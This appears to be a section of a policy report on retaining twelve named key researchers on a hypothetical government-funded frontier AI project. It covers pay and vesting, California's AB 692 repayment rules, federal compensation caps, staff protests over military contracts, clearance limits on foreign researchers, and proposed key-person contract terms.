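Shazeer returned to Google in August 2024 and announced his move to OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years later (exchange4media, *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join OpenAI*, 2026). A training lead who stayed only that long would miss the last 14 months of the San Francisco contract.

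Nobody outside the deal knows how much of the price was for Shazeer alone. If it was a tenth, Google paid $270 million for him, or about $12 million for each of the 22 months. Google did get valuable work in return. According to IBTimes UK's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?* (2026), many people credited him with helping Gemini close the gap on ChatGPT.

The headline figure is a poor guide to how strongly Google could hold Shazeer in 2026, because money already received drops out of the stay condition, just as vested shares do. Google's hold in June depended on the pay and shares that Shazeer would forfeit by leaving. Neither those terms nor OpenAI's offer is public. The case is good evidence that a very large payment may not secure three years of work, but it can't show whether better-designed deferred pay would have.

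Money may not have decided Noam Shazeer's move from Google to OpenAI. In statements quoted in *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (Moyo, 2026), Shazeer called leaving a difficult decision and praised the teams at both companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had wanted to work with him since the company's beginning and joked that it "only took 10 years." Such announcements are usually polite, so they are weak evidence of motive. But another $10 million probably matters less to someone who has already made hundreds of millions than to a new graduate, so a generous retention package can make the next one less effective.

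The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, had turned down a package from Meta that could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta called the description inaccurate. Tulloch joined Meta that October. Whatever changed in between, turning down the earlier offer did not guarantee that he would stay at Thinking Machines through the end of the year.

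### Listings and looser vesting

OpenAI was preparing to go public when it hired Shazeer. IBTimes UK reported that the company had filed confidentially in June 2026 for a listing and was aiming for September at the earliest. An approaching listing can give employees a strong reason to stay, because until it happens they can usually sell shares only when the company arranges a sale, and any unvested shares may soon be worth much more.

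The same prospect helps a lab recruit, because it can offer newcomers shares at the pre-listing price. Once the shares trade, employees typically have to wait up to six months before selling. They can then sell their vested shares, and some will be rich enough to do whatever they like. A three-year public project could easily begin before its contractor's listing and end well after it.

Competition for recruits has also led labs to loosen their vesting rules. In 2025 OpenAI cut the wait before a new employee's first shares vest from twelve months to six, and in December it told staff that it was abolishing the wait, according to the Wall Street Journal. Elon Musk's xAI had made a similar change. This makes hiring easier because newcomers no longer have to fear losing their job just before their first shares vest. But it also makes them harder to retain, because they can leave after a few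 months and keep some shares.

OpenAI's exit documents once allowed it to cancel the vested shares of departing employees who refused to promise not to criticize it. After Vox published the terms in May 2024, OpenAI dropped them and said it had never taken anyone's vested shares. Such a threat would affect the stay condition, because employees don't really own shares that a lab can take back. It would also give recruits a reason to distrust the lab's other promises.

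### Repayment terms in California

Stay-or-pay terms require employees who leave early to repay money or pay a set sum. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 692* (2025), known as AB 692, bans most of these terms in contracts made on or after January 1, 2026. It prohibits terms that require a worker to repay a debt because the job has ended, let an employer start or resume collecting a debt for that reason, or impose any "penalty, fee, or cost" on the worker for leaving.

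The law's definition of a penalty includes replacement fees, visa costs, lost profit and damages fixed in advance. If the lead researcher resigns and the government takes $1 million of the San Francisco lab's fee, the lab therefore can't use a contract term to make the researcher repay it. It is less clear whether the law also limits ordinary damages for breaking a fixed-term contract, because those come from general contract law rather than a special term.

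AB 692 has an exception for some signing bonuses. Cooley's *Action Required for Many Employers as New California Law Restricts Sign-On Bonuses* (2025) calls it narrow, and its conditions bear this out:

- The payment must come at the outset of employment and not depend on specific job performance.
- The repayment terms must be in a separate agreement, and the employee must have at least five business days to consult a lawyer.
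- The retention period can't exceed two years from payment, and the amount owed must fall in proportion to the time served, without interest.
- The employee must be able to choose to receive the money at the end of the period instead, with nothing to repay.
- The employer can demand repayment only if the employee chose to leave or lost the job for misconduct.

Suppose the lab hires a new researcher with a $3 million bonus and a two-year retention period. If the researcher quits after eight months, 16 of the 24 months remain and the lab can recover $2 million. After two years it can recover nothing, although the project still has a year to run.

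The exception would not help with most of the twelve key persons, because they already work at the lab. Greenberg Traurig (2025) notes that AB 692 limits repayment of retention bonuses for existing employees as well as signing bonuses for new ones. If the lab pays its training lead a bonus on the day the project starts and the lead leaves a month later, the lab probably can't get the money back, because it didn't pay the bonus at the outset of employment.

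The lab can avoid this by paying the bonus at the end. Someone who leaves before then doesn't receive it and owes nothing. Vesting works the same way. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), the Supreme Court of California upheld a plan under which a stockbroker who resigned lost unvested shares, because the broker had not yet earned them.

AB 692 also exempts contracts for buying, financing or leasing a home. A lab could perhaps lend a researcher money for a house and require repayment on departure, though a judge might be skeptical of a housing loan that was really a bonus. If a lab breaks the law, a worker can recover actual losses or $5,000, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. For twelve researchers, the minimum is $60,000 before legal fees, but the lab would lose far more from being unable to enforce the repayment term.

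Repayment terms can work better outside California. In 2023 England's High Court upheld a recruitment firm's claim to recover a £187,500 bonus from an employee who had resigned soon after receiving it. A London lab could therefore pay its researchers upfront with a reasonable chance of recovering the money if they leave early, while a San Francisco lab has to defer payment.

### What the government will reimburse

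Since July 2026, US officials have had to justify most new contracts that don't use a fixed price. But guidance from the FAR Council, which oversees federal purchasing rules, exempts research and development, so the San Francisco contract could still reimburse the lab's costs, including retention bonuses. It could not cover all of a star researcher's pay.

The U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts* limits how much of any one employee's annual compensation a contractor can charge to the government. It contains two versions of the limit, $625,000 and $487,000, because Congress passed two laws on the subject in December 2013. Agencies adopted the lower one, which rises each year with an official index of employment costs. The White House's *Contractor Compensation Cap for Contracts Awarded on or after June 24, 2014* (2024) gives a limit of $671,000 for 2025.

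The best available figure for the 2026 cap is $695,000. Shire and Buchanan (2026), who advise contractors, calculated it from the statutory formula in *Government Contractor Compensation Cap for Calendar Year (CY) 2026* because the Defense Department's auditors had not published a number by early January. They stress that the cap limits reimbursement, not pay. The lab can pay its training lead $5 million, but it must cover everything above $695,000 from its own funds.

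The limit generally applies to the total of salary, bonuses and deferred pay, so a researcher with a cash salary of $695,000 has reached it before receiving any shares. Separate cost rules exclude stock options and other pay that depends on changes in a share price. The lab can't avoid the limit by moving the twelve to a subcontractor, since the final rule in the Federal Register (2016) also covers subcontractors' employees.

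The head of an agency can make "narrowly targeted exceptions" to the limit on reimbursed pay for scientists, engineers and other specialists if the government needs those exceptions to keep its access to important skills. Frontier researchers seem to fit that description. In 2016 the White House explained that an agency must decide case by case, considering each person's duties, the amount taxpayers would reimburse, and whether that amount is reasonable. A contracting officer can't waive the limit in negotiations.

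Agencies have historically had little practice with such exceptions. GAO's *Contractor Compensation* (2013) found that the Defense Department had created none for scientists and engineers under an earlier cap, although the effect was minimal at that level. The report also recorded concern that a lower cap could lead companies to move people from government to commercial work. For an AI lab, that would mean moving the researchers the project wanted.

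Exceptions also attract political attention. The law requires an annual report to Congress on the people who receive them, including what work each person did and how much taxpayers paid for it. An agency head who approved $5 million for one researcher would have to defend a reimbursement more than twelve times the president's $400,000 salary.

Some Department of Energy contracts also require the contracting officer to approve the salary that the government will reimburse for each key person. Naming a researcher in the contract can therefore delay that researcher's raises. If a rival wants an answer by Friday and the officer needs a month, the lab must match the offer without knowing whether the government will reimburse the raise. The officer could reduce the delay by agreeing to a pay range in advance, though only within the federal limit or an approved exception.

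### The bill for twelve researchers

The cost of matching outside offers varies widely. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's stock-based pay in 2025 at about $1.5 million per employee on average, so $2 million a year is a low estimate of the cost of matching an offer to a key researcher. At the high end, the New York Times reported that year that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, then 24, about $250 million over four years. Few people receive such offers, but a list of twelve key persons might include one who does.

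At the 2026 limit, the project would reimburse about $25 million for the twelve researchers over three years, whatever they earned. Annual increases in the limit would add only $1 million to $2 million.

| Pay per researcher per year | Three-year cost for twelve | Share reimbursed | Left for the lab to pay | As a share of the $150 million fee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2 million | $72 million | 35% | $47 million | 31% |
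| $5 million | $180 million | 14% | $155 million | 103% |
| $10 million | $360 million | 7% | $335 million | 223% |

At about $4.9 million each, the unreimbursed pay would use up the lab's entire fee. Above that, the lab would lose money by assigning its best people to the project, and its managers would have good reason to list cheaper ones instead. This sum is much larger than any fee reduction that Energy Department contracts impose for losing key people. A lab might accept the loss if the work improved its commercial models or if it expected larger government contracts later.

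The project can't fully solve this by raising the fee. Federal law limits the fixed fee on a research contract to 15% of its estimated cost, which on $400 million a year is $60 million. The lab already receives $50 million. Even at the maximum fee, paying the twelve researchers $5 million each would leave the lab with only about $25 million over three years.

An exception for all twelve, at $5 million each, would raise the project's costs by about $52 million a year, or 13%. The lab would keep its fee and have much less reason to hold its best people back. But other researchers at the lab would soon learn what the twelve were earning and might ask for the same, and a rival could still offer any of the twelve $6 million.

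## Would researchers stay if their lab worked for a public project?

The stay condition includes both pay and N, the value of the job beyond money, and N could change as soon as the lab signs a contract with a government. One of the twelve key persons in San Francisco might be proud to work for the public, while another might refuse to build anything an army could use.

No frontier lab has handed its research over to a government, so nobody knows how many researchers would leave if one did. The closest evidence comes from why researchers leave labs now and how they have reacted to military customers.

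### Why researchers leave now

The best data are on Google DeepMind. Zeki Data, a British data company, used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Nolan (2026) reported the results for Fortune in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. DeepMind hired about twelve such people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two by the third quarter of 2026. In 2025, the ratio of hires to departures was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic.

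These ratios don't show how likely a given researcher is to leave. A ratio falls when a lab hires more slowly or when more people quit, and a fast-growing company like Anthropic will have a high one almost automatically. Zeki also left out managers and executives, so its count may miss some of the most prominent departures.

If two people joined DeepMind for each one who left, it gained about 31 specialists in language and multimodal models for every 19 it lost. The article describes a net loss of this expertise because these specialists made up 19.2% of the past year's leavers but only 15.6% of joiners. DeepMind may still have lost experience, since the data don't compare how good the two groups were.

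Of those who left, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Five current and former employees told Nolan that people were leaving because of money, low morale and frustration over Google's position in the AI race. Five people who agreed to talk to a reporter may not be representative, but the frustration had an obvious cause. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed a second target date in mid-July (Fortune, 2026).

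Some also disliked what their jobs had become. A former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 expected a research lab, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google." DeepMind had moved most of AlphaFold2's authors to other work within about a year. Of the 29 named authors, 13 have now left the lab.

A key-personnel clause can stop the lab from moving its training lead from the San Francisco project to a commercial product, but the project itself could change the lead's work just as much by setting new research goals.

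### Departures and dismissals over safety

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research on training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" and that neither employer was acting responsibly, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). He had been at Anthropic for four months. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before any of his shares there would have vested, so the prospect of losing them did not hold him. (He still owned shares in OpenAI, which made the sacrifice easier to afford.)

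Many researchers share Coxon's fears and stay. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that employees were more concerned the more senior they were. Marks added that companies keep building partly because they fear less responsible competitors. A researcher who accepts that reasoning can think the work is dangerous and still believe that quitting would make things worse.

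OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October is different because Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni did not choose to leave. The company said they had broken policies on handling sensitive information. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its interests, which the company denied, as Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak had heard only that the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator that OpenAI had brought in.

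If the three researchers had been key persons under the Department of Energy's clause, OpenAI could probably have treated a "breach of trust" as covered by the exception for conduct and integrity. The contracting officer would have learned of the dispute only when the researchers lost their access.

### When a whole team threatens to go

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire him to run a new AI lab. Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman, signed too. Altman returned as chief executive in less than a week, with a mostly new board.

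Because the board gave in, nobody learned how many people would have moved to Microsoft. Some may have signed because everyone around them had, and a planned sale of employees' shares, at a valuation of about $86 billion, gave them a financial reason to want the old leadership back. The threat was still believable because Microsoft had the computers and a license to OpenAI's technology, and it had promised jobs to everyone.

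Researchers will also accept smaller offers if they leave as a group. The training lead in the earlier example would leave only for more than $13 million, of which $2 million was the value of working with the same colleagues. If those colleagues are moving too, the lead loses that $2 million by staying and keeps it by going, so an offer just above $9 million is enough.

The twelve researchers in San Francisco may likewise be more loyal to each other, or to the lab's chief executive, than to the company. If a government forced out that chief executive over a policy dispute, it could lose most of the researchers on its list in a weekend.

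### Protests over military contracts

Google's employees have twice protested in large numbers against Pentagon work, with opposite results. In 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, and Amazon and Microsoft took over the work, according to Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026).

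The protests of 2026 began when Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. Nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies not to provide AI for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human control. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported that almost 400 of the first 450 or so signatories worked at Google. OpenAI signed a Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, then resigned on "principle", according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026).

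In April, Google agreed to let the military use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, had asked it to refuse (AFP, *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract*, 2026). The number of signatures later reached about 1,000.

| Protest | People counted | What the companies did |
| --- | --- | --- |
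| Google petition against Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 signatures; about a dozen resignations | Google let the contract end |
| Joint letter by Google and OpenAI staff, early 2026 | Nearly 900 signatures | Both companies made deals with the Pentagon |
| Letter to Google's chief executive, April 2026 | More than 600 signatures, later about 1,000 | Google signed the deal |
| Union bid at DeepMind in London, May 2026 | 98% of voting members of one union; the bid covers about 1,000 staff | Google said the process was at an early stage |

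The later Google protest drew a quarter as many signatures, though the company had roughly doubled in size. That does not prove that staff now object less. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a former employee who resigned over Maven told Fortune that layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining power and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organize. Many employees hadn't heard of the deal.

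### Few resignations, but perhaps important ones

At least two DeepMind employees publicly resigned over military contracts, which is 0.2% when compared with about 1,000 signatures. The true rate is probably higher, because people can leave without saying why, and Google's staff sign a lifetime promise not to disparage the company. British staff weren't told until November, by an executive, that Google would not enforce that promise against people who had left, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026).

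One of the two was Alex Turner, a research scientist. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), he writes that he expected Google to disregard the resignation of 100 ordinary research engineers, but not the loss of ten people it would struggle to replace. He decided he might need only one such person, Jeff Dean, who had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner gathered about 250 signatures asking Dean to act and wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and a review body. Google signed the contract without binding restrictions, and Turner left.

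Dean left in August. Turner regards this as honoring the pledge, but acknowledges that no public information links the departure to the Pentagon deal. According to a news report Turner quotes, Dean's group wanted the freedom of a startup, and Google's chief executive tried in several meetings to persuade them to stay.

Even without many resignations, the protests affected Google's position as a contractor. Some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on the company in March because it had dropped Maven in 2018 and might back out again. A public project choosing between labs would have the same reason to ask how each lab's staff felt about the work.

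The other DeepMind employee, Sofia Liguori, was a research engineer using AI to route electricity more efficiently. Nobody had asked her to work on weapons, but she objected to Google's contracts with the US and Israeli militaries. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that she stopped working the day after the April deal, using sick leave and holiday. She formally resigned on October 20, almost six months later.

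If a key person in San Francisco did the same, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's clause would cover the absence, but the Department of Energy's might not apply until the lab proposed a successor.

Neither clause deals well with someone who comes to work and does little. The campaign at DeepMind includes plans for "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini, according to Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026). The staff seeking a union also want an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. If the twelve had that right, the lab could keep them all employed and still be unable to assign them to the project.

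### Why some might prefer a public project

Researchers distinguish sharply between military and non-military public projects. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues reported a 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers. They had a lot of trust in international and scientific organizations to develop AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and little in national militaries. They overwhelmingly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons but objected much less to work on military logistics.

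Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) surveyed 160 AI professionals in the United States about working for the Pentagon. Their paper's title, *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, reflects the range of answers. More respondents felt positive than negative about Pentagon-funded AI projects, and humanitarian projects appealed much more than battlefield ones. The survey predates ChatGPT and did not single out senior staff at frontier labs, so it is better evidence of which projects would appeal to researchers than of how many key persons would stay.

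"Pacing the Frontier", a more recent statement published in July 2026, also supports public action. Its 1,324 signatories from AI companies asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" (quoted by Simon Willison) needed to control the pace of automated AI development. According to Fortune (2026), they included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

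Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Altman saying that OpenAI had helped to shape the statement's wording, so its staff risked little by signing. People who want governments to be able to slow AI down also may not want to work for one. But the statement suggests that a project with a credible plan to end the race could appeal to people like Coxon, who told Axios that pressure to race forces companies to cut corners.

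Hiring a single lab would give one competitor public money, though, while the others carried on racing. To end the race, the project would have to include the leading rivals, or governments would have to restrain them. A national project might also replace commercial rivalry with rivalry between states. Coxon complained of "excessive paranoia of China" as well as of OpenAI.

Safety rules would attract people only if they could be enforced. Google's contract with the Pentagon says that the company's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Fortune that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Researchers deciding whether to stay would therefore have good reason to read the contract itself.

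Computing power is a weaker attraction for people who already work at a frontier lab. In 2024 xAI already had 100,000 GPUs at one site, almost nine times the European Future AI Initiative's planned allocation. Frontier researchers also use the newest models first. Chandar and Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, point out that OpenAI's researchers have systems months ahead of the public, and that AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day the median researcher there works. Researchers could keep this early access if the public project ran inside their lab, but might lose it if the project put them on an isolated classified network.

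### Key persons the project might exclude

A researcher who wants to stay may not be allowed to, because under US rules only citizens can hold a regular security clearance. In rare cases, when the work urgently needs an unusual skill, the government can grant a foreign citizen limited access. That access never includes Top Secret material and covers only information the government could release to the person's own country.

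Seven of the twelve key persons are US citizens or permanent residents. If two of them are permanent residents, the United States could give regular clearances to only five of the twelve. Britain and France could each clear their own citizen, and an agreement between the three governments might let those two work on the project. The two Indian citizens, the Chinese citizen and the two permanent residents would probably still be excluded from the most secret work.

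Relying on an ally's security checks also has risks. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, whom Britain had cleared, came to Los Alamos in 1944 with a British team and passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union.

Foreign researchers are too important to AI for this to be a minor problem. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, by the US think tank MacroPolo, estimated the origins of researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top fifth who worked at US institutions, 38% had their first degree from China and 37% from the United States, so 63% had first studied abroad. A first degree is only a rough guide to birthplace and doesn't show present citizenship, since many of these people have become US citizens. The share who could not get a clearance is therefore lower than 63%, but probably still large.

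Even unclassified work can raise nationality problems. US export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the country as an export to that person's home country, though permanent residents are exempt. Employers generally may not favor citizens over permanent residents, but they may when a government contract requires it. So the contract's wording could determine whether the lab has to take some of its best people off the work.

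Citizens can be denied a clearance too. Investigators ask about relatives abroad, foreign investments, debts and drug use. An initial Top Secret clearance has often taken more than half a year, or a sixth of the San Francisco contract's length. The government can also revoke a clearance, as it did with Robert Oppenheimer's in 1954, nine years after the laboratory he directed had built the atomic bomb.

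Those who pass would have to accept limits on publishing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had begun delaying some sensitive papers on generative AI by six months, and Zeki's researchers think tighter publication rules may have made the lab less attractive. But 39% of DeepMind's recent leavers went to Anthropic and OpenAI, which keep much of how they train their best models secret, so a wish to publish can't explain most of those moves. Classification would matter more to researchers who joined a lab to do open science, as many of DeepMind's early staff did.

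## What can a public project do besides naming people in a contract?

Researchers may leave a public project over pay, politics or a failed clearance, and US contract law won't stop most of them. The project can still decide in advance what happens to its money and its models when they go. It can also hire the researchers itself, let their funding move with them, or organize the work so that it depends less on any one of them.

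### Stopping the money when people leave

Private equity funds depend heavily on a few people. Investors promise money, and the fund's managers draw on it to buy companies over several years, known as the investment period. Investors who chose a fund for its managers don't want other people to spend the remaining money if those managers leave.

ILPA, an association of such investors, recommends that the departure of key people automatically suspend the investment period, and that the suspension become permanent within 180 days unless a supermajority of investors votes to resume. Nobody has to prove that the manager did anything wrong. ILPA also advises investors to choose as key persons those who will determine the fund's results, whatever their titles.

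Preqin's *Remedial actions following key person events in investment funds* found that 97% of private equity funds suspend new investment after a key person event, for about 170 days on average. The manager keeps some income in the meantime. Under ILPA's model agreement, the fee during a suspension is calculated on the money already invested instead of the full amount investors promised, according to Mayer Brown's *Analysis of the ILPA Model Fund Agreement* (2020). If a fund has invested $300 million of a promised $1 billion and charges 2%, its annual fee falls from $20 million to $6 million.

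A public contract could contain a similar term, a key-person trigger, which gives the project new rights if named people leave for any reason. The US government already has some of these rights, since it can usually end a contract for its own convenience, and a standard clause lets the contracting officer stop work for up to 90 days. But an officer has to choose to use those powers, and may put off the decision for months. An automatic trigger would stop new work until somebody decides to restart it. This matters most in a joint project, because three governments might never agree to stop.

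Pausing costs an AI project more than it costs a fund, because a lab keeps paying for idle staff and rented chips, while investors keep the money a suspended fund doesn't spend. At $400 million a year, a 170-day pause could cost the San Francisco project $186 million. The trigger should therefore block new training runs but let the lab finish the current one, much as suspended funds can usually complete purchases already agreed.

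A trigger also gives researchers more bargaining power. If four departures stop the program, any four of the twelve can threaten to stop it.

### Making the deal depend on who signs

Before paying for a company, buyers check that its key people will join them. In 2024 the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy ZT, which designs and makes servers, for a base price of $4.9 billion. AMD planned to sell ZT's manufacturing business, so the server designers were a large part of what it was buying. Under AMD's *Stock Purchase Agreement* (2024), listed key employees sign employment agreements or offer letters that take effect when the sale closes. The most important of them signed theirs on the day AMD signed the purchase agreement. AMD could also refuse to close if another condition about employees was not met, but the schedule containing that condition is not public.

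Buyers of technology companies sometimes require a set share of the staff to agree to join them, such as all the founders and 80% of the engineers. In one merger agreement filed with the SEC, the US securities regulator, every key employee signed an offer letter and a three-year noncompete.

A closing condition protects the buyer only until the sale closes. After AMD paid, an employee who had signed could still quit. A public project can repeat the check by committing to one year at a time. The San Francisco contract could run for a year, with two one-year extensions that the project would grant only if ten of the twelve researchers were still working on it. At each renewal the lab could lose $50 million in fee, far more than any fee reduction in the Energy Department's contracts. However, a lab with only a year of guaranteed money would find it harder to rent computers for three years, and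 would probably charge the project for the risk.

### Hiring the person directly

If the project employed the training lead itself, no contractor could divert the lead to a commercial product, but the lead could still resign. According to *May an agency deny an employee the right to resign or retire*, guidance from the US Office of Personnel Management, federal employees may resign at any time and choose the date, even if their agency needs them during a pandemic. Federal pay for most technical specialists is also capped at around $200,000 a year, a tenth of what a key researcher might earn at the lab.

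An international organization could set its own pay and hire the Indian and Chinese researchers more easily than a US agency could. But a fixed-term post there would not stop them from leaving early. United Nations staff on fixed-term appointments, for example, can ordinarily resign on 30 days' notice.

Secondment, in which an employer lends someone to another organization, lets a researcher keep their lab salary. US law allows such loans between companies and the Defense Department. According to FindLaw's text of the statute, the department, the company and the employee sign an agreement for three months to two years, renewable up to a total of four. An employee who breaks the agreement owes the government all the expenses of the assignment unless the Secretary of Defense accepts the reason. Those expenses may be small because the company pays the salary.

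The statute has three features that make it a poor way to staff a frontier project:

- The company can end the assignment at any time and for any reason, so the lab could call its training lead back to a commercial model. The Energy Department's key-personnel clause at least requires approval for that.
- The company can't charge the person's pay to any federal contract, as the Department of Defense's *Information Paper* (2025) confirms. The lab would have to pay all twelve researchers itself.
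- The person may not see trade secrets or other nonpublic information of commercial value to their employer. Read literally, this could exclude the training lead from most of what the project discovers.

Congress seems to have intended smaller exchanges. A note to the statute, reproduced by CustomsMobile, limits each exchange program in quantum technology to ten participants, fewer than the twelve people in San Francisco.

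### Putting researchers in uniform

In June 2025 the Army swore in four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201. It added three more a year later, including a co-founder of Facebook's AI research group, according to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026). They advise senior officers and keep their civilian careers.

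A commission is the only one of these ties that can involve compulsion. The Air Reserve Personnel Center's *Officer Resignation of Reserve Commission* explains that reserve officers' appointments are indefinite and that their right to resign is restricted. In a national emergency, the president can order reservists to full-time duty for up to two years.

But the Army's ethics rules would keep the training lead off the project. An Army spokesperson said in DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) that the detachment's officers must withdraw from any matter that affects their financial interests, and that lawyers review each task they receive. The Army's chief technology officer gave the example of Shyam Sankar of Palantir, who has to stay out of AI programs but has helped with personnel management. A researcher who owned shares in the San Francisco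 lab would have to stay out of a contract that paid the lab $50 million a year.

A commission also does not keep anyone in a particular civilian job. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) listed Kevin Weil as OpenAI's chief product officer. A year later, the Army listed him as the company's former chief product officer.

The U.S. Army's *Direct Commission Program* accepts only US citizens without a second nationality, which would exclude more than half of the twelve. Others might refuse to join, as Bacher and his colleagues did at Los Alamos.

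| Tie to the person | What the person must do | How the person can leave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US government job | Do the job while employed | Resign at any time |
| Post in an international organization | Work until the term ends or a notice period expires | Give notice, 30 days for fixed-term UN staff |
| Secondment to the Defense Department | Serve the agreed period, normally up to two years | Stop, and perhaps repay expenses; the lab can also end it |
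| Reserve commission | Serve part-time, and deploy if ordered | Ask to resign, subject to military rules |

### Letting the money follow the researcher

Universities receive research grants, but the grants often depend on a named scientist, the principal investigator. Under US federal grant rules, the university needs the agency's approval if that person withdraws from the work for more than three months or cuts their time on it by 25%. If the scientist moves to another university, the National Science Foundation lets the original university propose a substitute or ask to end the grant. The agency will transfer the remaining money to the new university if both universities agree.

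The European Research Council gives scientists a stronger position by letting them ask to move their grants to another eligible institution, as long as the research remains feasible there. These grants are small by the standards of frontier AI, normally up to €2.5 million over five years for an established scientist.

The San Francisco project could set aside $10 million a year for the training lead's own research. If the lead moved to another lab, the money would pay for the same research there, and the project would be delayed by a few months but keep the lead. This arrangement would work better for a biologist, who can bring two students and a freezer of samples to a new lab. The training lead couldn't take the old lab's model, code or chips, and the other $390 million of annual spending would stay there. A portable grant would also make the lead more attractive to rivals, so it could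 cause the lead to leave.

Portable funding suits work that a small team can do almost anywhere, such as testing finished models for dangerous behavior. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a US charity, also employs the scientists it funds this way, and they continue to work in laboratories at their universities. A public project could similarly employ a few safety researchers inside the AI lab, if the lab were willing to share confidential information with another organization's employees.

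### Depending less on any one person

The cheapest protection is a deputy who has already done the job. ILPA wants fund managers to tell investors who the likely successors are once they have identified them. An AI project could go further and require each deputy to lead a smaller training run while the lead is away. US bank regulators have long recommended that staff in sensitive posts take two consecutive weeks off every year, because fraud is harder to hide when someone else does the work. At an AI project, the same absence would reveal what the training lead had never written down. If twelve deputies earning $2 million each spent a tenth of their time learning their leads' jobs, that time would cost $2.4 million a year.

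A contract can also require a minimum number of qualified people instead of naming them. US rules for nuclear control rooms require a plant with one reactor running to have at least two senior operators and two other operators on each shift. This works because a license shows who is qualified. Nobody licenses people to train AI models, so the project would have to use a measure of experience, such as how many people have worked on two earlier large training runs. DeepSeek's stable core of authors suggests that an outsider can identify such a group. A lab could still meet the minimum by assigning its weaker veterans.

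Shared records help newcomers, especially records of failed experiments and the reasons for major decisions. But they can't replace the skill that Jaravel and colleagues thought people develop by working together.

Government technical staff working inside the team could keep some of this knowledge in government and tell the contracting officer whether a key person was really working on the project. The secondment statute also allows this. Defense Department employees at grade 12 or above (roughly, experienced specialists) can work at a company, and must then serve the government for twice as long as they were away. However, two years in a frontier lab would make them attractive recruits, and those who break the service commitment would again only have to repay money.

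Finally, the project could hire more than one lab. In 2014 NASA hired both Boeing, for up to $4.2 billion, and SpaceX, for up to $2.6 billion, to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. When Boeing's capsule developed faults on its first crewed flight in 2024, NASA brought the two astronauts home in a SpaceX capsule. Hiring a second AI lab on the same terms would cost another $450 million a year. The project could instead pay the second lab perhaps $40 million a year to keep a small team familiar with the work, but the first lab would then have to show its methods to a competitor.

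### Terms for the San Francisco contract

In plain words, the project and the lab could agree to the following:

1. The contract names twelve researchers and a deputy for each. The twelve spend at least 80% of their working time on the project. The two sides review the names every six months.
2. The lab tells the project within two working days of learning that a named researcher or deputy plans to leave, will be away for more than 30 working days, or wants other work.
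3. The lab may not divert any of the twelve without written approval, and the contracting officer answers within 15 days. During an unapproved diversion, the lab gives up one twelfth of its fee and the person counts as gone.
4. When one of the twelve goes, the deputy takes over immediately, without a charge or further approval. The lab names a new deputy within 60 days.
5. At least 30 people on the project have worked on two of the lab's earlier large training runs, and three of them have led one. Six public technical staff work in the team and check this.
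6. The trigger applies if the training lead and the lead's deputy both go within three months, if four of the twelve go within six months, or if the team is below its minimum strength for 30 days. The reason doesn't matter.
7. Once the trigger applies, the lab starts no new training run. The project continues to pay allowable costs and half the fee. The lab proposes a recovery plan within 30 days, and the contract ends after 90 days unless two of the three governments vote to continue.
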